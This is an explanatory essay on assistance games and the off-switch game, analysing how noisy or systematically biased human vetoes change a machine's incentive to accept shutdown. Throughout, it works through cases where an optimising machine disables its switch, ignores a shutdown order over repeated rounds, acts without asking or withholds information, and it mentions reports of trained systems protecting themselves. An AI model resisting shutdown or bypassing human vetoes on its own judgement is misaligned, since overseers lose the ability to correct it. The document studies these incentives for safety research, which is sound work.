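# Do systematic human biases defeat the safety incentives of assistance games?

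## Why would a machine let itself be switched off, and what does that assume about people?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, developed it in the 2010s to address an old worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that a machine pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A machine in an assistance game has a reason to leave the switch alone. The person knows her goals and the machine does not, so her reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something bad for her.

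The argument assumes that a person's decision to stop the machine reflects what is good for her, but people's decisions don't always do that. Some mistakes are random. Others follow a pattern, as when people are impatient, hold false beliefs about how things work, or change their answer when somebody rewords the question. Random mistakes weaken the machine's reason to accept correction. It is harder to say whether patterned mistakes eliminate that reason altogether.

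### Machines that do not know the goal

The usual way to give a machine a goal is a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses backgammon as an easy example. Every position before the end of the game scores zero, and the final one scores between −192 and +192, depending on who won and how. The machine then looks for the moves that lead to the most reward.

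In principle, a reward function can describe people's goals too. Someone enjoying a garden gets positive reward from smelling a rose (though not from smelling it a hundred times in a row) and negative reward from a thorn in the finger. But nobody can write such a function down in full, and a machine that optimises a nearly right one can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

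A robot ordered to fetch coffee can't do so while it is off, so a clever enough robot has a reason to disable its off switch. The general point, which Russell credits to Omohundro (2008), is that staying on is useful for almost any goal. Russell stresses that the argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines a definite goal. He sets out three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell argues that the uncertainty matters because people provide further evidence of their preferences whenever they act. If the machine could learn nothing more, it would do best to maximise the average over all the goals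 it considers possible, which is just another fixed goal.

Much of the field has since moved away from assistance games. The Hindustan Times article *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reported Russell's view that around 2020 developers turned to training systems to imitate people, and that such systems protect themselves in tests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the early papers about assistance games, told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that the games are above all an analytical tool. He did not claim that building one with the methods of the time would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe. The results below therefore concern an idealised design, and their value is in showing which assumptions the safety argument needs.

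### How an assistance game works

In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, a person and a robot share a world. At each step both see its current state and choose an action, and the world moves to a new state. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a hidden quantity θ that stands for what the person cares about. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches her.

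This setup is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Plain inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of inferring somebody's reward function from their behaviour. In CIRL, the robot pursues the person's reward without copying it (it should learn that she wants coffee without wanting any for itself), and she may act differently because the robot is learning from her.

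In their office-supplies example, θ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the person values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). So the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

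Suppose every value of θ is equally likely initially, and the robot assumes that the person makes whatever she likes best. If she makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. A person with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. If she makes two, she gets 1.04 from her own work and 46.8 from the robot's. She does better by making one of each. This gives up 0.04 from her own work, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of both, which is worth 50 to her.

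What the robot learns depends on its human model, meaning its assumption about how a person's reward function leads to her behaviour. Two paperclips are good evidence about θ if the person makes what she likes, but not if she picked up the wrong box of wire, and the robot can't tell which happened from the paperclips alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision about shutdown. The machine is considering one action, such as booking a person a particular flight. The action is worth U to her, and U may be negative. She knows U, but the machine has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution over its possible values.

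The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch. If the machine defers, it proposes the action, and the person either stops it or lets it go ahead. Both players get the same payoff.

| The machine's move | If the person would stop it | If the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
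| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

A rational person stops the machine exactly when U is below 0, so deferring to her yields the larger of U and 0. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Deferring therefore does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, and so also on average over the machine's belief about U.

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the machine's best alternative:

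Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the form Δ takes with a rational person, where E is the average over the machine's belief. In that case, by Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, Δ is never negative. If the machine's belief gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive, so deferring is the only best move. The theorem holds for a belief of any shape, even if the machine is nearly sure the action is good.

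If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, acting at once is worth the mean, 0.5, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth the average of the larger of U and 0, which is 0.698, so Δ is 0.698 − 0.5 = 0.198. This is also the expected loss that the person's veto prevents. Under this belief, the action has about a 31 per cent chance of being harmful, and the average harm in those cases is about 0.64, which multiply to give 0.198.

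Δ changes a good deal with the machine's belief about U. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, Δ drops to 0.042, and if it is 2, Δ rises to 0.573. A machine more confident that its plan is good, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, has a Δ of only 0.008. If the machine is certain of U, Δ is zero because it gains nothing by asking. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call the normal curve an unrealistic assumption. The exact numbers depend on it, but the sign of Δ does not as long as the person is rational.

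Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their theorem to a rule from decision theory, that free information never hurts a rational chooser. A driver who can check a free traffic report before picking a road does at least as well as one who can't, because she can always ignore it and take the road she would have taken anyway. In the off-switch game, the person's choice serves as the traffic report, and it reveals whether U is above or below zero.

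Unlike the driver, though, who may ignore a bad report, a machine that has deferred cannot overrule the person if she switches it off. This makes no difference if she is rational, since she does exactly what the machine would have done had it known U. But deferring hands over the decision as well as asking for advice, so if she errs, the machine can no longer rely on the rule about free information.

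### What the theorem takes for granted

For the machine to have a reason to defer, her choice must at least depend on U. Suppose that in the worked case she decides by tossing a coin. Deferring is then worth 0.25, half the 0.5 the machine expects from acting at once, so it does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of switch to a lightning strike. The switch may turn the machine off, but it gives no information about whether the action was bad, so a machine of this kind has no reason to leave itself open to it.

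The person also has to know U, the value of the machine's proposed action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* but keep her perfectly rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a 1.0 computer, for a payoff of −5, and code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on a 2.0 computer, for −1. Refusing to run the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code, the average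 is 1.75. So a machine that shares the goals of a rational person can still have a reason to bypass her, just because each of them knows something the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues note that their model also keeps the assumptions that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round, and that the two players have identical payoffs. They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on the first of these assumptions.

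Rationality is the assumption that real people most plainly break. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider noisily rational people, who choose better options more often and make fewer random mistakes when more is at stake. They acknowledge that this is a very simple kind of error and that human decision-making is hard to model. Russell, too, grants that people are irrational and weak-willed, and he looks to better cognitive models for help.

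### Noise and bias

Random noise is error with no fixed direction. Someone who types the code to her front door every evening will sometimes hit a wrong key, but a different one each time, so an observer who watched her for a month could easily work out the code. A systematic bias is an error that goes the same way whenever the same situation recurs. Someone who always underestimates the drive to the airport leaves too late for every flight, and watching her for longer does not average the error out. An observer who assumed that she estimated the drive correctly would grow more and more confident that she likes to arrive at the last minute.

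The same contrast applies to the off switch. A noisy person sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one, but she stops bad actions more often than good ones, so her choice still carries information about U. A biased person may stop the same kind of good action every time. For example, someone who greatly overestimates the danger of flying might veto every flight the machine proposes, including flights to places she would love.

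Her case involves two separate questions. One is whether Δ is positive, so that the machine accepts correction by proposing the flight and abiding by her veto. The other is whether it learns the right reward function, and so discovers that she would love the places the flights go to. In a single round of the off-switch game, only the first question matters, because the game ends before the machine can use anything it has learned. In a longer assistance game, each veto stops an action and also gives the machine data about her reward function.

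Deferring to a person and understanding what she wants don't always go together. If the machine assumes she is rational, it defers every time, as Theorem 1 implies it should, but wrongly concludes from her vetoes that the trips are bad for her. If it knows about her fear and corrects for it, it may learn accurately that she would enjoy the trip, which leaves it less to gain by asking her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

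Over many rounds, a machine that fails to learn what a person wants can also stop accepting her correction. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a repeated version of the game in which the machine's set of possible reward functions left out some things the person cared about. The machine could become "confidently wrong" about her, and if enough was missing, it might disobey her in the first round.

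## How much random error can the incentive to defer survive?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the noisily rational person's mistakes an exact form. If the machine proposes an action worth U to her, she lets it run with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the noise level. At β = 1 she allows an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time, and she stops an action worth −3 equally often. With an action worth 0.1 she does barely better than a coin toss, but a mistake there costs her only 0.1. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss whatever the stakes.

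With π(U) in place of a rational person's choice, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The table gives Δ for the earlier example, in which the machine's belief about U is a normal curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

| Noise level β | Chance she stops an action worth −1 | Chance she stops an action worth +1 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 |
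| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | −0.104 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −0.25 |

The incentive to defer shrinks steadily as the human's choices get noisier. It reaches zero at β = 1, and beyond that point the machine does better by acting without asking.

### Two terms that pull against each other

Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper splits Δ into a gain and a loss. If the machine's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

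Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The slope π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her. Its average, E[π′], measures how closely her decisions track her interests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely interpret it as a measure of her rationality. The factor σ² appears because her judgement is worth more to a machine that knows less. The product σ²E[π′] is the covariance between U and her chance of allowing the action.

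C is the event that she corrects the machine by overriding what it would have done on its own best guess. She does this by stopping the action if μ is positive and by letting it run if μ is negative. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the expected loss from these corrections would be if they were independent of U.

If the person is rational, the first term in the example is 0.352 and the second is 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.154, which gives 0.198, as before. At β = 1 she overrides the machine more often, about 40 per cent of the time, and her decisions track U less closely. Both terms are then 0.199 and cancel. If she decides by coin toss, the first term is zero, leaving only the loss of 0.25.

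If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to stop better actions more often than worse ones, the machine never defers. The slope can also be small because she is too predictable. If she presses the switch almost every time, the machine learns very little from her choice, even if her noise level is low.

### The break-even noise level

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary where Δ = 0 for several beliefs but give no formula for it. For a normally distributed belief, a formula follows from their definition of Δ in a few lines.

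Suppose μ is positive, so that the machine's best alternative is to act at once. Asking then makes a difference only when she stops the action, and

Δ = −E[U × (1 − π(U))] = −E[U / (1 + exp(U/β))]

For any positive u, stopping a bad action worth −u saves her u, and stopping a good action worth u costs her u. Under the normal belief, the good action is exp(2μu/σ²) times as probable as the bad one. A noisily rational person, however, is exp(u/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. If 1/β equals 2μ/σ², these two factors are equal for every u, so the expected savings and losses cancel and Δ is zero.

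Lowering β makes her likelier to stop the bad action and less likely to stop the good one, which raises Δ at every u. The same argument works in mirror image when μ is negative and the alternative is switching off. So

Δ > 0 exactly when β < σ²/(2|μ|)

With mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the limit is β = 1, as in the table. If μ = 0, there is no limit, which agrees with the paper's finding that a machine with no leaning either way should defer at every noise level.

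Doubling the machine's uncertainty quadruples the noise level at which it stops deferring, and doubling |μ| halves that level. These limits assume that her mistakes get rarer as the stakes rise. If she instead presses the wrong button at a fixed rate ε regardless of the stakes, deferring loses ε times the average size of U. The machine stops deferring once that loss exceeds the value of Δ with a rational person. The table compares the two kinds of error.

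| Mean of the belief | Standard deviation | Chance the action is good | Highest β at which the machine defers | Highest fixed error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.25 | 0.4% |

The first and last rows have the same limit on β but very different limits on a fixed error rate. In the last row the typical action is worth about 2, and a person with β = 0.25 almost never gets such an action wrong. The machine in that row would bypass a person who errs once in a hundred decisions regardless of the stakes.

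### Certainty, and a toddler in a car

As σ shrinks to zero, so does the limit on β. Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper covers that extreme: if the machine is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the machine knows that an action is worth 2 and that she wrongly stops such actions 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth 1.9 and acting is worth 2, so it acts. (The paper prints the two cases of the formula behind this corollary the wrong way round. The corollary holds once they are swapped.)

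Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that giving the child an obvious way to turn the car off would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and if something were wrong with its driving, a toddler could hardly tell what. They attribute the problem to the child's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Under the formula, a car whose belief about the trip has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 defers only to a passenger with β below 0.0625. At that limit, the passenger would have to recognise and stop a trip worth −0.2 about 96 per cent of the time.

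Few people would want the toddler to control the switch, so a machine that refuses to defer isn't always wrong. But the same calculation can lead a car that is wrongly sure of itself to refuse to defer to a competent adult passenger.

A designer could try to guard against this by making the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled that approach with a machine that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

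### Noise averages out of what the machine learns

Random errors do less damage to what the machine learns about her. The essay *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* gives the example of a shopper who values a cordless keyboard at $25, give or take a random error with a standard deviation of $5. One answer could easily be off by $5, but if her errors are independent, the average of 25 answers is typically off by about $1, and the average of 100 by about 50 cents.

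The same thing happens with vetoes. Suppose an action is worth 0.5 to her and her noise level β is 0.5. She allows it 73 per cent of the time. If the machine proposes it 100 times, it should see about 73 approvals, give or take four or five, which is clearly more than half. Since it knows β, it can also work back from the 73 per cent to the value of 0.5. A rational person would approve all 100 times, so the machine would learn only that the action is good, not how good.

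If the machine has the wrong β, it gets the size of U wrong but not its sign. If it assumed β = 1 in the example, it would conclude that the action is worth 1. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a more general version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person gives a robot an order in every round, and the robot uses the orders to estimate her reward function. If the robot acts on the estimate that makes her orders most probable, it chooses the same actions whichever noise level it assumes, because a wrong β only changes the scale of the estimate. This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that also uses prior beliefs, because β then determines how much weight her orders get relative to the prior.

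Milli and colleagues also simulated the game, with ten possible actions in each round. The robot eventually earned more for the person than a robot that always obeyed. When the person's orders were more random, the robot learned more slowly, but its final advantage was larger because there were more bad orders to improve on.

The robot has to disobey to gain that advantage. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. Refusing an order is not quite the same as bypassing a veto, but the break-even formula also implies that the machine has less reason to defer as it learns. After the 100 proposals above, its uncertainty about U has fallen from 1 to about 0.11, and the highest β at which it would defer in a single round has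 fallen from 1 to about 0.01, while the person's noise level is still 0.5. Averaging out her errors therefore improves the machine's estimate and removes its reason to ask her. She loses little from this if the estimate is right.

### Learning and deferring in one model

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, combine the two steps. They treat the off switch as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends the other a message. Here the person's message is a set of her choices between pairs of options. The machine estimates her preferences from these choices, then acts on a new proposal, does nothing or defers to her. She is boundedly rational, meaning that her abilities limit how well she chooses. The model represents this by adding a separate random error to the value of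 each option she compares, both when she makes the choices in the message and when she decides whether to use the switch.

As in the off-switch paper, a machine with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers to her, and an uncertain one may or may not, depending on the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues get the same result from a second model, in which she declines to choose when two options are too close for her to tell apart. They point out that forcing her to choose in such cases adds noise, because she will sometimes name the worse option.

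*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* simulates a machine that learns a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices and then decides what to do. Over 1,000 runs, the machine never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would. With each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, it deferred in some runs, at broadly similar rates. This confirms the theorem in a working system, but the test is an easy one because the simulated person makes exactly the kind of error that the machine expects.

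### Repeated games, long plans and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, the person judges a single action, and there is no penalty for asking her. Freedman and Gleave vary each of these conditions and find that small changes are enough to break the guarantee.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds. The machine has two possible actions, worth −1 and +1 to the human, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and she tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, skip the round and propose the other action next time, so it ignores her even though she has made no mistake. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait". A rational person would then say "shut down" only if no other action were worth proposing, so the machine would have no reason to stay on.

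A longer game also makes her job harder, because the machine may propose whole plans, with branches for what she might say later, and people judge long plans less reliably than single actions. Freedman and Gleave expect her errors to grow with the length of the plan, which makes the machine increasingly willing to disregard her. They suggest that she approve only plans in which the machine checks with her before each small, easily judged step.

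But that means asking a great many questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be close to useless. In the single-round game, any utility lost by asking is subtracted from Δ. If a question loses 0.15 in the worked example, the machine still defers to a rational person, for whom Δ was 0.198, but no longer to one with β = 0.5, for whom Δ was 0.105. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts utility for both the machine's asking and the person's checking, so a correction has to gain more than the two together lose. In the signalling game, once sending messages reduces utility, a machine that is certain of the person's preferences bypasses even a rational person.

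Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the switch is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn about U some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the machine can find out, as well as on whether its confidence is justified.

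Freedman and Gleave think these failures need not be catastrophic. The machines in their examples mostly pause, wait for more information or fall back on a cautious option, and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the person has just vetoed. They suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree and call for research on how much safety partial openness provides.

This reassurance applies better to the repeated game than to a noisy person. When Δ is negative and μ is positive, the machine acts at once and she gets no chance to veto. At β = 2 in the worked example, acting is worth 0.5 to her on average and deferring is worth 0.396, so being bypassed is in her interest if the machine's belief is accurate. But she still faces a 31 per cent chance that the action is harmful, and she can't stop it.

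## What happens if the errors are systematic and the machine knows it?

The woman who overestimates the danger of flying is consistent, and would turn down the same flight every time. In a simple model, she lets the machine book a flight only if the trip is worth at least b to her. A rational person would accept anything worth more than zero, so b measures her bias. If b is 1, she turns down every flight worth less than 1. Someone with a negative b is too trusting, and if b is −1, she allows any action that harms her by less than 1.

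Suppose that the machine knows b exactly. It can then predict her mistakes, and the question is whether it still gains by asking her.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ for any rule by which the person decides, so her threshold can go straight into their formula. As before, if μ is positive, asking changes the outcome only when she stops the action. So

Δ = −Pr(U < b) × E[U | U < b]

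Δ is the chance that she stops the action, multiplied by the average harm that her stops prevent. If the actions she stops are good on average, Δ is negative.

For a normal belief, the formula needs two standard functions. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the point z. Φ(z) is its running total, the share of the curve that lies to the left of z. With z = (b − μ)/σ, the distance from the machine's mean to her threshold in standard deviations, she stops the action with probability Φ(z). A textbook result, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* lists among its lemmas, then gives

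Δ = σφ(z) − μΦ(z)

This is a special case of Theorem 2, with σφ(z) as the gain and μΦ(z) as the loss. With mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 and b = 1, z is 0.5, so Δ = 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.691 = 0.006. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Her threshold b | Share of proposals she stops | Average value of the actions she stops | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | −1.44 | 0.096 |
| 0 (rational) | 31% | −0.64 | 0.198 |
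| 0.5 | 50% | −0.30 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 69% | −0.01 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 84% | +0.21 | −0.179 |

Small biases barely matter. At b = 0.1, Δ is still 0.196, because the only good actions she stops are worth almost nothing. At b = 1, more than half of her vetoes are mistakes, yet the machine still has a slight reason to ask, because the good actions she stops are worth 0.5 on average and the bad ones −0.64.

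When b = 1.5, the machine no longer has a reason to defer to the human. If she orders it to stop, it learns only that U is below 1.5, and U averages +0.21 in those cases. A machine that could hear the order and then choose would carry on. In the off-switch game, the machine can't overrule her once it has asked, so it acts without asking.

If the machine's belief is accurate, she is better off on average when it bypasses her, as a very noisy person is, because acting is worth 0.5 to her and asking is worth 0.32. But while a noisy person misses some harmful actions, the over-cautious person with b = 1.5 would veto all of them. The machine removes that veto because she would also block too many good actions.

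### How a known bias compares with known noise

A noisily rational person can be described as someone whose threshold for allowing an action varies. Each time the machine asks, she draws a new threshold at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.81 times β, and allows the action if U is above the threshold. A biased person's threshold is fixed, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly.

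Small systematic errors cause about the same loss as small errors that vary around zero with the same typical size. If the human's threshold is off by t, she misjudges only the actions worth between 0 and t, and the resulting loss grows roughly with t².

For larger errors, the direction of the error begins to matter. At β = 0.5 her threshold varies with a standard deviation of 0.91, and Δ is 0.105. A fixed threshold of −0.91 gives almost the same Δ, 0.108, but a fixed threshold of +0.91 gives only 0.037. The next table shows that the machine stops deferring to an over-cautious person at a smaller error size than to an erratic one. Its last column converts the break-even noise level into the spread of her thresholds.

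| Mean of the belief | Standard deviation | Highest fixed threshold b at which the machine asks | Share of proposals she stops at that b | Highest spread of random thresholds at which the machine asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 38% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 70% | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.71 | 87% | 7.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 6% | 0.45 |

The last row is the most uncomfortable, because a machine that is nearly sure its action is good would bypass a person who stops only 6 per cent of its proposals. The second and third rows show how much uncertainty helps, since a machine with twice the standard deviation tolerates a bias well over twice as large. A machine with no leaning either way (μ = 0) always asks, however biased the person is, just as it does with a noisy person.

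Bias and noise also have different effects when the machine is certain of U. With noise, such a machine never gains by asking, because the person might slip. With a fixed threshold of 1, it knows exactly when she will go wrong. It loses nothing by asking if U is 2, because she will agree, but if U is 0.5 she will refuse, so it acts without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches a similar result for a person who can't tell close options apart, which is also a non-random error. In that case, a machine that is certain of her preferences has a reason to avoid asking only when the two options are too close for her to distinguish.

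The lack of randomness has a drawback too. The machine could work out U from a noisy person's varying answers, but the person with a fixed threshold gives the same answer every time. The machine learns from her first veto that U is below b, and it learns nothing more from later ones.

### Too cautious or too trusting

The person with b = −1 errs by as much as the person with b = 1, but in the opposite direction, and a machine with a positive mean has a clear incentive to defer to her. It would have an incentive to defer for any negative b, because she stops only actions worth less than b. Those actions are all harmful, so the machine gains from every veto. As b falls, she stops fewer actions and Δ shrinks towards zero, but it never becomes negative.

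If the machine expects the action to be bad, its best alternative to asking is to switch itself off, so asking changes the outcome only when the person lets the action run. Δ is then the probability that she allows the action multiplied by the average value of the actions she allows. With mean −0.5, standard deviation 1 and b = −1.5, the actions she allows average −0.21 and Δ is −0.179, so the machine switches itself off without asking. An over-cautious person does not cause this problem here, because she approves only good actions.

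| | The machine expects the action to be good | The machine expects the action to be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious person | May act without asking | Always asks |
| Over-permissive person | Always asks | May switch itself off without asking |

Only one of the four cases leads to a machine acting against the wishes of the person in charge. If the machine switches itself off unasked, she loses some good actions, but an off switch exists to provide that outcome. So a known bias threatens the safety incentive mainly when she is too cautious and the machine is optimistic. These conditions can easily occur together. A machine that knows she is afraid of flying but judges trains normally would ask her about the trains and might book the flights without asking.

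Her errors leave the machine's incentive to defer intact, but they make her veto much less useful. With b = −1, the machine always puts its proposal to her, and she catches only about one in five of the harmful ones.

### A person who picks the worse option

To cover any pattern of error, Wängberg and colleagues model a person who chooses the better of two options with some probability p and the worse one otherwise. Choosing the worse of two options is the same as maximising the negative of her utility, so they treat her as a perfectly rational player to whom chance has given either her own utility function or its exact opposite. In the second case she and the machine are opponents, although the machine is still trying to do what is good for her.

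The probability p can differ between good and bad actions, so the model has room for systematic bias. According to their main theorem, the machine's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and her chance of choosing correctly in each case. The machine prefers acting to asking if the expected value of the good actions she would wrongly stop exceeds the expected harm from the bad actions she would rightly stop. (The paper misprints this condition, but it follows from the derivation.)

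In the worked example, good actions add 0.698 to the machine's average and bad ones subtract 0.198. If the human stops every bad action, the machine asks as long as she wrongly stops fewer than 28 per cent of the good ones. If she never stops a good action, it asks no matter how few bad ones she stops. The asymmetry between caution and permissiveness therefore doesn't depend on the errors taking the form of a threshold.

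Wängberg and colleagues present the five numbers as sufficient for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality, but this is too strong. Their calculation multiplies the person's chance of allowing a good action by the average value of all good actions, which works only if she is as likely to stop a very good action as a slightly good one. The person with b = 1 stops 55 per cent of good actions, but they are the less valuable ones. Calculating Δ for her from the five numbers gives −0.19, when the true value is 0.006, so a machine using the theorem would bypass her when it ought to ask.

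*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects to the model on other grounds, calling it counterintuitive to assume that a person minimises her own utility. When p = 0, she gets every decision wrong. Her answers would then be perfectly informative if the machine could do the reverse of what she ordered, but the off-switch game doesn't allow that. Asking her is worth −0.198, so the machine acts without asking her.

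### Mistakes that come from a partial view

People also make predictable mistakes because they can't see everything. In the partially observable off-switch game, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls the most general variant of the off-switch game, a perfectly rational person errs for this reason. If the machine always asks in the file-deletion example, she refuses code that would have worked on version 1.0 and agrees to code that will fail on version 2.0. Both policies are right given what she can see, but they produce the same mistakes whenever the same situation recurs, and the machine can predict them.

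The machine's incentive to ask depends on which code it holds. With the older code, asking is worth −0.5 on average and running it is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. With the newer code, asking is worth 2.5 and both alternatives are worth 0, so Δ is 2.5. The best plan is therefore to ask only about the newer code. Garber and colleagues describe a side effect of this plan as implicit communication. A person who knows the plan can infer from the question that the code is new, and then her refusal on version 1.0 is no longer a mistake.

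Garber and colleagues prove two limiting results. If the machine has no useful information that the person lacks, it can always defer without loss, which generalises Theorem 1 to people who don't know everything. If she has no useful information that the machine lacks, it never needs to ask. One might expect deference to rise steadily between these extremes as she learns more, but it doesn't. In a variant of the example there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

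| Her version | Payoff from running type A code | Payoff from running type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to ask every time. She refuses on both kinds of version 1 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can refuse only on 1.0. Always asking would then give an average payoff of 7/6, but the machine can get 4/3 by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. Her extra information therefore raises the payoff for both of them and leads the machine to defer to her less.

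Letting the machine communicate a little more can also reduce deference if the channel is limited. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, an earlier and fuller version of the work, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that one additional message can take a machine from always asking to almost never asking. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.

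These plans are demanding because the person has to work out what the machine's question implies. Garber and colleagues therefore also study someone who ignores that implication and decides on her own information alone. They regard her as more realistic, citing experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about one another. The odd effects on deference still occur in this case. Giving her better information can also lower the payoff, so a machine that shares her goals could have a reason to withhold information from her.

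*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* works through an example of this kind of error. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which makes the grasp worth −840. The floor operator can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent and values a safe grasp at 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. She would step in only if she thought a hazard was more than about 34 per cent likely. The robot doesn't ask her, because asking would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her mind. It goes ahead with the grasp, and the stack falls.

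Here an over-permissive person faces a robot that expects harm. The robot in this model can only act or ask. In the off-switch game it would have switched itself off, so the accident depends on the lack of that option as well as on her partial view. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop the grasp, and asking would be worthwhile.

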